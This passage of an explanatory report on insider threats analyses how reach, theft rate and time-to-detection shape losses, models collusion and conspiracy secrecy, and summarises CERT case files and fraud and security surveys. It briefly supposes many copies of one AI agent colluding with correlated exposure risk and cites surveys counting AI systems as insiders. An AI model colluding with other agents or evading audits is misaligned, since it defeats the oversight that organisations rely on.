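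Controls on such acts have to work beforehand. The company could keep a second copy of the key somewhere the administrator can't reach, or require two people to delete it. It could also delay every deletion by 24 hours to give colleagues time to cancel it.

Counting records can also be misleading, because some are worth far more than others. Suppose criminals would pay $1,000 for the record of each of the 5,000 wealthiest customers and $1 for each of the other 1,995,000. The whole database is worth about $7 million to a thief. An employee who copies 8,000 records at random gets about $28,000 worth. One who knows which customers are wealthy copies those first and gets about $5 million worth, more than 70% of the total, without a script. The time limit in the first example therefore does little to limit the damage.

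Some secrets are even more concentrated. Cappelli and colleagues describe an employee of a manufacturer who stole blueprints containing trade secrets worth $100 million and sold them to a Taiwanese competitor. A single record with the address of a witness in hiding could get that person killed. Stopping the insider doesn't end the harm in such cases, because whoever has the information can still use it or pass it on. Least privilege is the most useful control for this kind of information, since slowing down copying or detecting the theft quickly doesn't help much.

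The formula also fails when an insider can use borrowed money, because they can then lose more than the organisation has given them. Suppose a trader at a bank controls $10 million and can use it as a 5% deposit on investments worth $200 million. If those investments fall by 20%, the bank loses $40 million, four times the deposit. V therefore has to include everything the insider can commit the organisation to pay, which is often hard to calculate and may depend on the market.

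A trader's rate of loss can also grow. Someone who loses a $1 million bet and keeps doubling the bet to win the money back will have lost $1,023 million after ten losses in a row. Catching them one bet earlier would save $512 million, about half the total. A constant r would greatly understate the value of catching such a trader quickly.

The window T in the formula ends when someone stops the insider, but a logic bomb can delete files months after its author has left. For this kind of attack, T has to run until someone finds and removes the program. Closing the author's account doesn't help if the program runs under another one. Cappelli and colleagues recommend controls on changes to systems. A rule that a second programmer must read new code before it runs could stop an insider from planting a logic bomb.

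### How collusion gets past one person's limits

People working together can get past limits that would stop each of them alone. If the clerk needs a manager's signature for payments above $5,000 and the manager joins the scheme, the two can steal up to the manager's limit. A database administrator who controls the log could also give them more time.

The other person may be from outside the organisation. Cappelli and colleagues report that outsiders had recruited half of the insiders who stole or altered information for financial gain. An outsider might, for example, supply a script or find a buyer for the card numbers.

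Collusion has a cost, because each participant might confess, boast, quarrel with the others or make a careless mistake. Suppose each one has a 5% chance per year of exposing the scheme, independently of the others. The chance that one person keeps the secret for a year is 95%. The chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each person. The chance of exposure is whatever remains:

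Chance of exposure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is each person's yearly chance of exposing the scheme and n is the number of people.

| People in the scheme | Chance of exposure within one year | Within five years | Average time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 19.5 years |
| 3 | 14% | 54% | 6.5 years |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 1 year |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same throughout the year. It shows that collusion raises V or r but shortens T. If each new member only does more of the same, these effects cancel out. One clerk stealing $60,000 a year would take about $1.17 million on average before exposure. Three clerks would steal three times as fast but last a third as long, so they would take the same total and each get about $390,000.

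It makes sense for thieves to recruit another member only if that person brings something the others lack, such as a manager's signature or control of the log. A company should therefore worry more about a friendship between a clerk and the person who checks the clerk's work than about one between two clerks.

But participants' risks may not be independent. If only a yearly audit could expose a scheme of twenty people, and the audit has a 5% chance of finding it, the yearly risk stays at 5%. The same might be true of many copies of one AI agent. Family ties could also make people less likely to betray each other. But a single arrest could lead several participants to confess.

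### Estimates of how long groups keep secrets

The 5% figure is an assumption, and the real figure is hard to measure. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLOS ONE, 2016), Grimes tried to estimate it from three exposed conspiracies. He wanted to test whether the people supposedly behind a faked moon landing, for example, could have kept quiet.

The first case was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which involved up to 30,000 people over six years. The second was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US health officials left men untreated, and which involved up to 6,700 people over 25 years. The third was misleading forensic work at the FBI, which involved up to 500 people over six years. Grimes assumed that each conspiracy had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and used this to calculate the yearly risk of exposure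 per person. The risk was about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI.

Using the lowest estimate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. With the FBI estimate, the same formula gives a maximum of only 42 people. If each person had a 5% chance of exposing the secret each year, the chance of exposure over five years would exceed 5% even with one person.

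Grimes's formula also differs slightly from the simple one because it treats the yearly chance of exposure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, as the average number of leaks per year, φ. The chance of exposure after t years is then 1 − e^(−φt), where e is about 2.718. For twenty people with a 5% risk each, the chance of exposure in the first year is 47%, compared with 64% under the simple formula.

The two formulas nearly agree for small risks, but φ can never exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year under Grimes's formula can never exceed 63%, however many people know the secret. His formula therefore understates the risk of exposure for very large conspiracies. Grimes found that a moon-landing hoax involving NASA's 411,000 workers would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 3.68 years. The simple formula gives 1.8 years with the same risk per person.

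*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, pointed out a different error. Grimes had used a formula for constant risk in cases where the risk changed as conspirators died. Some of his graphs therefore showed a secret becoming less likely to have already come out as time passed, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk year by year. The results for groups of constant size did not change. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected version but still calculates φ the same way, so the 63% cap remains.

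The data are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the numbers of people are guesses, since the PRISM figure counts everyone at the agency, including janitors. If only 300 people knew about the programme, the risk per person would be 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

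In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that studying only exposed conspiracies is likely to make the estimated risk of exposure too high, because nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. Counting whole agencies makes the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. Grimes acknowledged both problems but thought the true risk was probably higher than the estimates.

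The estimates are even less useful for insider fraud. Robbins notes that none of the three cases involved a small group of 10 or 20 people, and most fraud schemes are probably even smaller. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, such as auditors, which could matter more in a company than a confession. Larger groups are plausibly easier to expose, but this result follows from the assumption that each extra person adds some risk, and three cases are too few to estimate how much.

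Hagen's most useful objection for employers is that a leak often isn't enough to end a conspiracy. An AT&T technician and two National Security Agency employees had disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden revealed PRISM in 2013, but with little effect. Snowden brought documents that proved the surveillance. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, also tried several times before he succeeded. A colleague who reports a fraud may have only a suspicion, and the thieves can carry on until someone with the power to stop them checks the payments.

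## What criminal case files show

The reach, rate and window of real insiders are hard to find out because employers seldom publish the details. In 2002, CERT and the US Secret Service, which investigates computer fraud, began a joint project to collect them. They gathered about 150 cases from between 1996 and 2002 in US banks, telephone companies, government offices and other organisations that the country depends on.

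For each case, the researchers used court records, investigators' reports, news articles and interviews to answer several hundred questions about the insider, the employer and the method. They worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. A case was eligible if the Secret Service had investigated it as computer fraud, or if it appeared in a database of news or court records. The files therefore leave out insiders whom nobody noticed and those whose employers kept the matter private.

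The project published its reports under one main title, *Insider Threat Study*, and some cases appear in more than one report. For example, the reports on banking and on sabotage both describe a dismissed administrator who disabled a computer system for three days. Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008), in *Insider Threat Study*, covered 52 incidents in information technology and telecommunications, an industry that also accounted for 63% of the sabotage cases. Adding the reports' totals together would probably count many insiders twice.

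### Bank employees who used ordinary commands

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents at banks, credit unions and other financial firms. The 26 insiders committed fraud in 15 of the incidents, stole intellectual property in four and sabotaged computers in four.

Most of these insiders needed little technical skill. They used simple, legitimate commands in 87% of the incidents and ran a script or program in only two (9%). Fewer than a quarter held technical jobs. In 78% of the incidents, the insider had an active account and permission to use it. For instance, two credit union employees whose job was to update people's credit reports took money to delete bad entries and invent good ones, which led to losses of more than $215,000.

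However, these percentages count incidents, not dollars. Losses ranged from $168 to more than $691 million, and one of the largest involved technical skill. A currency trader who lost his bank over $600 million had written much of the software that the bank used to record, confirm and audit trades, and he kept changing it to hide his losses. The fraud lasted about five years. His skill mainly lengthened the window, T, but the bank had also failed to separate duties. The auditors reported to the trader's supervisor, and when they raised concerns they were told to stop, in case he became frustrated and quit.

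Some less skilled insiders also learned when to act. One told the researchers that audits made it risky to steal at the end of the month, riskier at the end of the quarter and riskiest at the end of the year, so he chose other times. An audit on a known date limits an insider's time (T) much less than a surprise audit does, since the insider can prepare for it. Customers detected 35% of the incidents, while auditing and monitoring caught 22%.

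In 85% of the incidents, someone else knew at least part of what the insider was planning or doing. These people were mostly accomplices or stood to benefit, so they had little reason to report it. A person who shares the profits probably adds less risk of exposure than a colleague who finds out by accident, whereas the simple model of collusion assumes that each extra person adds the same risk.

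### Saboteurs who had already left

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to harm an organisation or a particular person. It excluded insiders whose main motive was money. Each percentage is based only on the cases where the answer was known, so the number of cases varies between figures.

The saboteurs differed from the bank insiders in almost every respect. When they attacked, 59% were former employees or contractors. Some 86% had held technical jobs, and system administrators were the largest group. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents, and 58% of the attacks took place outside normal working hours.

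Nine in ten of these saboteurs had received administrator rights or other privileged access when they were hired, but only 43% still had permission to use the system when they attacked it. In 26% of the cases, the employer had not disabled the access of someone who had left. In another 31%, the employer had disabled it and the insider got in anyway. A third of the saboteurs used another person's username and password, and a fifth used an account they had created without permission. Some also used shared accounts. Of the 26 employers for which information was available, 65% did not change the passwords of shared accounts when an employee left.

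A software developer lost his job just before Christmas. Three weeks later he logged in remotely with a former colleague's password, defaced the company's website and emailed customers their own passwords. An investigation failed to identify him. About six weeks after that he got in again, ran a script that reset every password on the network and changed 4,000 prices. He had no official access on either occasion, so an estimate of V based on the company's list of permissions would have included none of this damage.

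Skill and access are hard to separate in these cases because the same people usually had both, but the methods suggest that access mattered more. In 61% of the cases, the saboteur used only relatively simple methods, such as ordinary user commands or physical damage. The others used scripts, logic bombs and similar tools. An administrator can delete a database with one short command, which an accounts clerk with the same technical knowledge couldn't run without administrator rights.

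Most of the losses were fairly small. 42% of the organisations lost $20,000 or less, and about 2% lost more than $10 million. Employers usually discovered the sabotage when data looked wrong or a system stopped working, after much of the damage had been done.

### CERT's model of sabotage

CERT later used these cases to describe how an employee becomes a saboteur. For *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) selected the 30 cases with enough information and diagrammed how one event led to another, including feedback loops, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause.

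The process starts with an unmet expectation. Suppose an administrator has run a company's network alone for years, keeps personal files on its servers and decides who gets which equipment. Nobody objects, so the administrator comes to expect this freedom and gradually wants more. Then a new supervisor starts enforcing the rules. A missed promotion or a small bonus could also leave an expectation unmet.

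The administrator becomes disgruntled and might start to arrive late, quarrel with colleagues or do their work badly. In 97% of the 30 cases, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the attack. The employer may respond with a reprimand or a demotion. This can stop the behaviour, but it can also make the employee angrier, which leads to worse behaviour and further punishment. According to Moore and colleagues, the outcome depends largely on the employee's personality and history.

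Next, the employee sets up hidden access, for example by creating a secret account, installing a program to control the network from home or collecting other people's passwords. In the 30 cases, three-quarters of the saboteurs had created access their employer didn't know about, and 87% had taken technical steps towards the attack that the employer didn't detect.

Access can also become hidden when an employer forgets granting it. For example, a manager gives a programmer the administrator password during a busy period, and nobody records this. When the manager leaves, the company no longer knows that the programmer has the password.

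Preparation can also increase the damage. Keeney and colleagues give more detail about the logic bomb that cost a manufacturer $10 million. Before it ran, the administrator had moved the manufacturing software onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. This raised V, because the company could no longer restore what the bomb deleted. (Keeney and colleagues report that the company dismissed him, while the Software Engineering Institute's later course has him resigning.)

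The attack typically follows dismissal or resignation. After the employer closes the accounts it knows about, the former employee uses a secret one. The employer could prevent the damage altogether by removing this hidden access before the attack. Moore and colleagues recommend keeping a record of who has which passwords, checking regularly for unauthorised accounts and watching more closely when an employee's behaviour causes concern.

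Employers may do the opposite because of what Moore and colleagues call the trust trap. A manager who trusts an employee monitors them less and so discovers fewer warning signs. The employee then seems safer, so the manager monitors them even less.

The model plausibly describes how revenge develops but, like many of the classifications, it explains past cases more easily than it predicts new ones. Moore and colleagues found that all 30 saboteurs had personal predispositions towards such behaviour. This category includes drug addiction, previous arrests, serious personality conflicts and an inability to conform to rules. It is so broad that the researchers could probably have found something that fit in most people's histories. They also acknowledge that their recommendations come from expert opinion, because the files rarely recorded whether a control worked.

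Some saboteurs don't fit the model well. Kowalski and colleagues describe a telecommunications employee who used a contractor's badge to enter the network control room and shut down the system that gave emergency operators callers' addresses. He also stole 55 backup tapes. He wanted to impress a new supervisor by rescuing the system, not to take revenge on his employer. A search for angry employees might have missed him, but checking who used the badge could have caught him.

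### Frauds that lasted for years

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 financial fraud cases from 2005 onwards, mostly at banks and other financial firms. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds and outsiders committed 13. The researchers chose cases from Secret Service files in which the offender had used information technology, the victim was a US organisation and what happened was reliably confirmed. All but one of the insider cases ended in a finding of guilt.

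Only six of the 80 cases involved offenders in technical jobs, even though the selection excluded employees who simply took cash from a drawer, which should have favoured people with technical skills. In 57 cases the offender used access they had been given or got round a procedure by non-technical means. Some altered customers' bank statements and delivered them by hand.

These insiders had worked for their employers for more than five years on average before they began stealing. The fraud then went undetected for almost 32 months, and employers took nearly five more to report it to law enforcement. These averages come from the 47 insider cases with known dates. Elsewhere, Cummings and colleagues report an average duration of about 25 months across 61 cases, possibly including some by outsiders. The typical fraud therefore probably lasted two to three years, although individual cases varied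 widely.

An accountant at a staffing agency paid herself through a fake employee for six years. She took more than $100,000, or about $1,400 a month. The agency's owner, who supervised her, discovered the missing money only when preparing to buy a house.

Cummings and colleagues concluded that "low and slow" fraud does more damage. Schemes shorter than 32 months cost an average of about $383,000, and longer ones cost about $479,000, only 25% more. The researchers acknowledge that they found no definitive correlation between duration and loss. Offenders in the longer schemes generally stole less per month, which may be why the schemes lasted. This is consistent with the earlier example of an employee who copies records just slowly enough to avoid an alert.

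The figures for non-managers show how rate and window combine:

| Type of job | People | Average duration | Average loss | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | 41 months | $472,096 | $11,627 |
| Customer service | 14 | 10 months | $191,338 | $18,350 |
| Technical | 4 | 26 months | $104,430 | $4,041 |
| Analysis | 3 | 20 months | $54,785 | $2,785 |

Customer service staff stole faster than accountants, but accountants caused more than twice the loss because they continued for four times as long. Accountants often do the checks that would reveal a theft, whereas a customer with money missing from an account may complain within weeks. The groups are very small, so one unusual case could change the ranking.

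Managers and other senior staff made up 31 of the 61 insiders whose rank was known. Their schemes lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for non-managers. The median loss they caused was $200,106, compared with $112,188 for non-managers. The average losses were $1.5 million and $288,000, but one very large case distorts the managers' figure. Dividing each median loss by the average duration gives about $6,000 a month for both groups. This rough calculation suggests that managers did more damage mainly because they had more time.

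A manager's authority helps explain the extra time. Fewer people supervise managers, and subordinates may carry out part of a fraud without realising it. They may also hesitate to report a boss who breaks a rule for an apparently good reason, such as taking a statement to a valued customer in person. Cummings and colleagues recommend checking managers and accountants more often than other staff, and having someone outside the manager's chain of command do the checks.

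Only 13 of the 67 insiders are known to have had accomplices, though the files are unclear about another 14. Nine of the 13 worked only with outsiders, one only with other insiders and three with both. The outsiders often sold stolen customer data or posed as account holders. One branch manager, for example, supplied the details of 25 customers to a man his father had met in prison, whose team then went into banks with false identification and withdrew $228,000.

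Among the frauds whose method of detection was known, audits found 41%, and customer complaints or colleagues' suspicions exposed most of the rest. Fraud-detection software found only 6%. Cummings and colleagues point out that the software may have stopped other frauds before they did enough damage to reach the Secret Service, so the low figure doesn't prove that it was useless.

Fraud and sabotage call for different controls. Many saboteurs used access that should have ended with their jobs, so employers can prevent much sabotage by finding and closing such access. Fraudsters mostly used access that their jobs required, so a second person's approval and frequent checks are more useful against fraud. In one case described by Kowalski and colleagues, an employee processed health insurance claims that nobody else had to check. He approved false claims from organised criminals, and the scheme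 diverted nearly $20 million.

However, some frauds depend on access that an employee no longer needs. An employee in a telecommunications company's payroll department moved to a job that didn't require access to payroll accounts, but the company didn't remove her access. She passed the details of 1,500 colleagues to an associate, who used them for more than 100 identity thefts. The damage exceeded $1 million.

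### Spies and length of service

*Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) compares saboteurs from CERT's case files with Americans who had spied on their own country. People in both groups tended to have personal predispositions that increased the risk, and most had experienced stressful events. Other people could often see worrying behaviour before and during the offence. In many cases the employer ignored or missed broken rules, and weak controls on access made both kinds of offence easier.

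Band and colleagues argued that sabotage and espionage are variations of the same behaviour, and that the same safeguards might work against both. The similarities are useful for deciding which employees need help or closer attention. But the timing of the two crimes differs greatly. Saboteurs often attack after their employment ends, whereas spies usually have to keep their jobs to go on collecting secrets, and so have a strong reason to seem loyal.

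This also limits what an employer can learn by investigating people before hiring them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began spying for Moscow in 1979, three years after his background investigation, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2001. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, began spying for Israel in 1984, five years after investigators had last reviewed him. Both men may have been trustworthy when the government checked them. The fraudsters worked for more than five years on average before their first known theft, which suggests that they too were honest when hired, although some may have started stealing earlier than anyone discovered.

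### Insiders missing from the files

Many insider cases never reach the police. According to Kowalski and colleagues, the usual reasons are that the damage was too small, the evidence was too weak or the employer feared bad publicity. Cummings and colleagues add that prosecution is expensive and sentences are often mild. An employer is more likely to go to the police after a large loss, or when it needs them to search a house or recover money. The cases in criminal files are therefore probably more damaging than the typical insider case.

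Undetected insiders could bias the results in the other direction. The average of 32 months covers only detected frauds, and the most successful schemes may still be running. The study's dates also limit the length of the schemes it could include, since a fraud that began in 2005 could have lasted at most about seven years before the report appeared in July 2012. But small frauds that an employer discovered within a week and dealt with privately are also missing. Nobody knows which omission affects the average more.

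Criminal case files also tend to overrepresent sabotage and underrepresent data theft, even if researchers classify every case correctly. Sabotage usually attracts attention because somebody notices when a server stops working. An employee who copies a customer list leaves the original in place, so the company may never know.

Criminal case files lack information about honest employees, which is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to predict insider crime. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of saboteurs had attracted attention for worrying or inappropriate behaviour, including lateness, arguments and poor work. Plenty of people who never harm their employer also arrive late and argue. If 80% of them had attracted attention for such behaviour too, it would not help to identify who was dangerous.

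Men committed 96% of the sabotage, while women committed about two-thirds of the insider frauds in the 2012 study. Cummings and colleagues warn that their fraud figure may reflect how many women held the relevant jobs. The sabotage figure may likewise reflect how many men held technical posts, where most of the saboteurs worked. To find out whether sex, lateness or a technical job predicts insider crime, researchers would need the same information about colleagues who had similar access and did no harm.

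## What loss surveys show about rank, time and collusion

Surveys of fraud investigators and security managers cover thousands of cases, but give much less detail about each one than criminal case files do. The case files cover too few people to separate the effects of rank, time and accomplices.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has surveyed its members since 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Occupational fraud means deliberately misusing an employer's resources or assets for personal enrichment. It includes false invoices, bribes and falsified accounts, but not sabotage for revenge.

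ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them.

Because respondents chose their largest case, the losses are probably higher than in ordinary workplace fraud. The survey, like criminal case files, omits undiscovered frauds. However, employers referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement, so the survey includes many frauds that would not appear in court records.

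### Executives steal faster and for longer

| Rank | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Managers | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owners and executives | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

The median loss from employees' frauds was $50,000, so half cost more and half cost less. The median loss for owners and executives was 9.5 times as high. They stole about 3.3 times as much per month and continued for about 2.9 times as long, which multiplies to roughly 9.5. The formula for the most damage an insider can do uses the same multiplication, rate by window (r × T), to calculate the limit that time sets.

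The rate of theft and its duration contribute about equally to the gap between what executives and employees take. Executives would take about $166,000 if they stole at their usual rate but stopped after 8 months, and about $145,000 if they stole at the employees' rate for 23 months. Either change would remove most of the gap.

Managers took 2.5 times as much as employees, mainly because they stole for longer. They stole 1.4 times as fast and for 1.75 times as long. This fits the 2012 study of financial fraud cases, in which managers and other staff took similar amounts per month. The difference between managers and executives comes more from speed. Executives stole 2.3 times as fast as managers and for 1.6 times as long.

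Authority could explain both parts. An executive can approve larger payments than a clerk, and fewer people check them. Executives also have less to fear if they are caught. Employers dismissed 75% of the employees who committed fraud but only 52% of the owners and executives. They imposed no internal punishment on 12% of these owners and executives, compared with 2% of the employees.

The survey shows only that higher rank and larger losses go together. The median loss also rises with length of service, from $50,000 for people with less than a year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years. Long-serving staff are more likely to be senior, but they may also know more about which checks their colleagues skip. The survey doesn't separate these explanations.

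When someone falsifies a company's accounts, ACFE records the size of the false entry as the loss, so a chief executive who overstates profits by $5 million counts as causing a $5 million loss, even if they gained only a $200,000 bonus. False accounts appear in 6% of all cases, but in 20% of those by people in executive or upper management. This probably makes executives' monthly loss rate look somewhat higher than the rate at which they took money.

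Technical skill seems to matter less than access to money. IT staff committed 4% of the frauds, with a median loss of $150,000, while accounting staff committed 13%, with a median loss of $164,000. But a fraud survey is a poor test of how much skill matters, because it leaves out the sabotage that system administrators are best placed to commit.

The monthly figures in the table also need care. Each one equals the median loss divided by the median duration, which can differ greatly from what a typical thief takes in a month. Suppose three employees commit the following frauds:

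| Fraud | Loss | Duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | 20 months | $500 |
| Second | $50,000 | 2 months | $25,000 |
| Third | $200,000 | 8 months | $25,000 |

The three employees' median loss is $50,000 and their median duration is 8 months, the same as ACFE's figures for employees. Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives about $6,300 a month, but two of the three stole four times as fast. Splitting the executives' gap into speed and time therefore usefully describes the medians, but doesn't measure how any one executive behaved.

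### Longer frauds cost more

In ACFE's survey, a third of the frauds ended within six months and had a median loss of $40,000. Those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000, about 28 times as much.

| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss | Rough loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 | $11,400 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $9,700 |
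| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $14,700 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | At most $18,300 |

The last column divides each median loss by the midpoint of its duration range, such as 9.5 months for frauds of 7 to 12 months. The final row uses 61 months, the shortest duration that row covers. For the first four years, the rough monthly loss stays between about $8,000 and $11,000, so the total grows roughly in proportion to time. Executives steal faster and their frauds last longer, so they probably make up a larger share of the longest frauds, which could explain why the monthly loss rises after four years.

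The 2012 study found a much weaker link between duration and loss. Schemes that lasted more than 32 months cost only 25% more than shorter ones. ACFE's sample is 30 times as large, so its figures are probably the better guide to fraud in general. But even in ACFE's data, some long schemes cost little. False expense claims had a median duration of 18 months and cost only $1,900 a month.

Early detection should therefore save money. Frauds lasted a median of 6 months when employers discovered them through surveillance, 7 months when automated monitoring discovered them, and 24 months when the police told the employer. Monitoring may not explain the whole difference, because the frauds that software can find might also be the ones that a person would notice early. Automated monitoring found only 3% of the cases, while tips exposed 43%, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

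ACFE also compared employers with and without particular controls. Median losses were 53% lower where employers actively monitored their data, and 50% lower where they carried out surprise audits. Employers that carry out surprise audits probably have other good controls too, so adding audits alone might not halve losses.

### Groups take more in the same time

| People in the scheme | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
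|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Groups of three or more took almost six times as much as people acting alone. The median duration was 12 months for both, so the whole difference comes from how much they took per month.

In ACFE's data, schemes run by larger groups lasted as long as those run by one person, whereas the simple model of collusion predicts that a scheme with three people should last about a third as long. This could be because thieves recruit the people who would otherwise have caught them, such as the manager who approves payments. It could also be that auditors or colleagues outside the scheme expose most schemes, and their chance of noticing may not depend much on how many people take part.

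The way ACFE chose its cases might also hide a difference in how soon groups and single thieves are caught. A group that quarrels after two weeks, having stolen $3,000, is unlikely to be any investigator's largest case. Even so, employers shouldn't count on catching a large group sooner than a single thief.

The survey doesn't show how much each member of a group gained. If every group in the last row had exactly three people, each would take about $9,000 a month, twice as much as someone acting alone. If the groups averaged six people, each person's share would be slightly less than a lone thief's. Recruiting accomplices is clearly worse for the employer, but it may not always increase what each thief gains.

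Some of the extra loss probably comes from the kind of fraud that groups commit. Corruption cost $12,500 a month, more than any other kind except false accounts, and more than half of the corruption cases involved several people. A purchasing manager who takes bribes needs a supplier to pay them. The median loss was also higher when outsiders took part, at $372,000 with customers and $240,000 with suppliers, compared with $200,000 for schemes with other employees. Requiring a second employee's signature would not help much against a bribe if the invoice is genuine and only the price is too high.

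### A few cases make up most of the losses

The average loss in ACFE's survey was $1,457,000, 14 times the median of $104,000. A few very large frauds raise the average, but the median would stay the same even if the largest fraud were ten times bigger.

ACFE also reports that a quarter of the frauds cost $22,000 or less, and three-quarters cost $600,000 or less. In a group of 100 frauds with this distribution, the smallest 25 would cost at most $22,000 each, the next 25 at most $104,000 each and the next 25 at most $600,000 each. Together these 75 frauds would cost no more than about $18 million. At the average loss, all 100 would cost about $146 million, so the largest 25 would account for at least 87% of the money and the smallest 50 for about 2% at most.

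The true concentration is probably higher, because ACFE capped the largest losses before calculating the average. It replaced every loss in the top 2.5% with the loss at the boundary of that group, partly so that nobody could identify the most expensive cases.

Controls that halved the loss from each fraud in the cheaper half would save only about 1% of the total loss. Preventing one of the most expensive frauds could save far more, but a company might go decades without one, so it would struggle to tell whether its controls worked.

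Rank also predicts extreme losses less well than typical ones. A quarter of the employees' frauds cost $305,000 or more, over twice the median for managers. The average loss was $890,000 for employees and $4,198,000 for owners and executives, or 4.7 times as much, while the median was 9.5 times as much. Reducing the largest losses may have lowered the executives' average more than the employees'. A junior employee usually does less harm than an executive, but a company that checks only its executives would miss some very expensive frauds.

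The survey is also the source of an often-quoted estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, which ACFE projects to more than $5.5 trillion a year worldwide. The 5% is based on what investigators believe, not on adding up the cases.

### What security surveys count

Surveys of security staff cover more than fraud. For *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), the US research firm Ponemon Institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organisations. It carried out the study for DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats. The study included incidents caused by careless staff and by outsiders who logged in with stolen passwords.

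Organisations in the study spent an average of $19.5 million a year on these incidents. All of them had suffered at least one material incident, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical company spends.

| Cause | Share of incidents | Average cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or mistaken staff | 53% | $747,107 |
| Malicious insiders | 27% | $742,125 |
| Stolen passwords | 20% | $842,462 |

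In Ponemon Institute's figures, a careless employee costs as much as a malicious one, probably because the institute mainly measured the cost of responding to incidents, including monitoring, investigation, containment and repair. An investigator may need as long to find out what happened to a misdirected file as to a stolen one. ACFE instead measured how much the employer lost to the fraud itself.

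Different definitions can change the result even when the same institute does the research. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found an average cost of $4.92 million per malicious insider incident, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). That is more than six times the figure in the DTEX study, although the institute works on both studies. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average breach of any kind at $4.99 million. IBM studies data breaches, whereas the DTEX study includes many smaller incidents, which could account for much of the difference.

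The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers, and 587 reported an insider incident in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. On average, they attributed 43% of incidents to carelessness or accidents, 29% to deliberate abuse and 28% to AI or other autonomous systems. These percentages count incidents of every size, so an AI tool that opened one wrong file could count as much as a large theft.

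Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses case records instead of opinions. Almost a hundred organisations, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supplied data on more than 22,000 breaches, all confirmed cases of someone obtaining data without authorisation. Insiders were involved in 12% of the breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. Verizon counts former employees as outsiders, so an administrator who logs in after being dismissed would not appear in the 12%.

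Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 of Verizon's breaches, just under 4% of the total. The 27% and 29% in the other two surveys are shares of insider incidents only. As a share of the roughly 2,700 Verizon breaches that involved insiders, deliberate misuse was about 28%.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the surveys define deliberate acts differently. In Verizon's data, convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, financial gain in 33% and a grudge in 4%. A typical example of convenience is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Malicious insiders are therefore a small part of Verizon's data. Some of the fall in misuse since 2024 comes from a change in the mix of organisations that supplied records.

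Survey estimates also vary on how many organisations have insider incidents. In the Trellix survey, 98% reported one within a year. Gurucul's *The Machine is Now the Insider*, from another security company, puts the figure at 90%. PwC's *Insider risk* (2026), a survey of senior leaders by the accounting firm, found only 33%. A security officer who sees every misdirected email will probably report more incidents than a finance director who hears only about the serious ones.

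### What sponsorship does to the figures

A company that sells protection against insiders benefits when the problem looks common, expensive and solvable. It can influence the numbers without inventing them, by deciding what to count, whom to ask and which results to advertise.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) does not prove that insider risk programmes save money, although DTEX claims on its download page for the full study that the return on managing insider risk "is Now Proven". DTEX says that companies with a programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. But the study compared companies that had chosen to set up a programme with those that hadn't, and the first group might also have had better managers or more cautious staff. To prove the saving, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar companies, or study the same companies before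 and after they started a programme while allowing for other changes.

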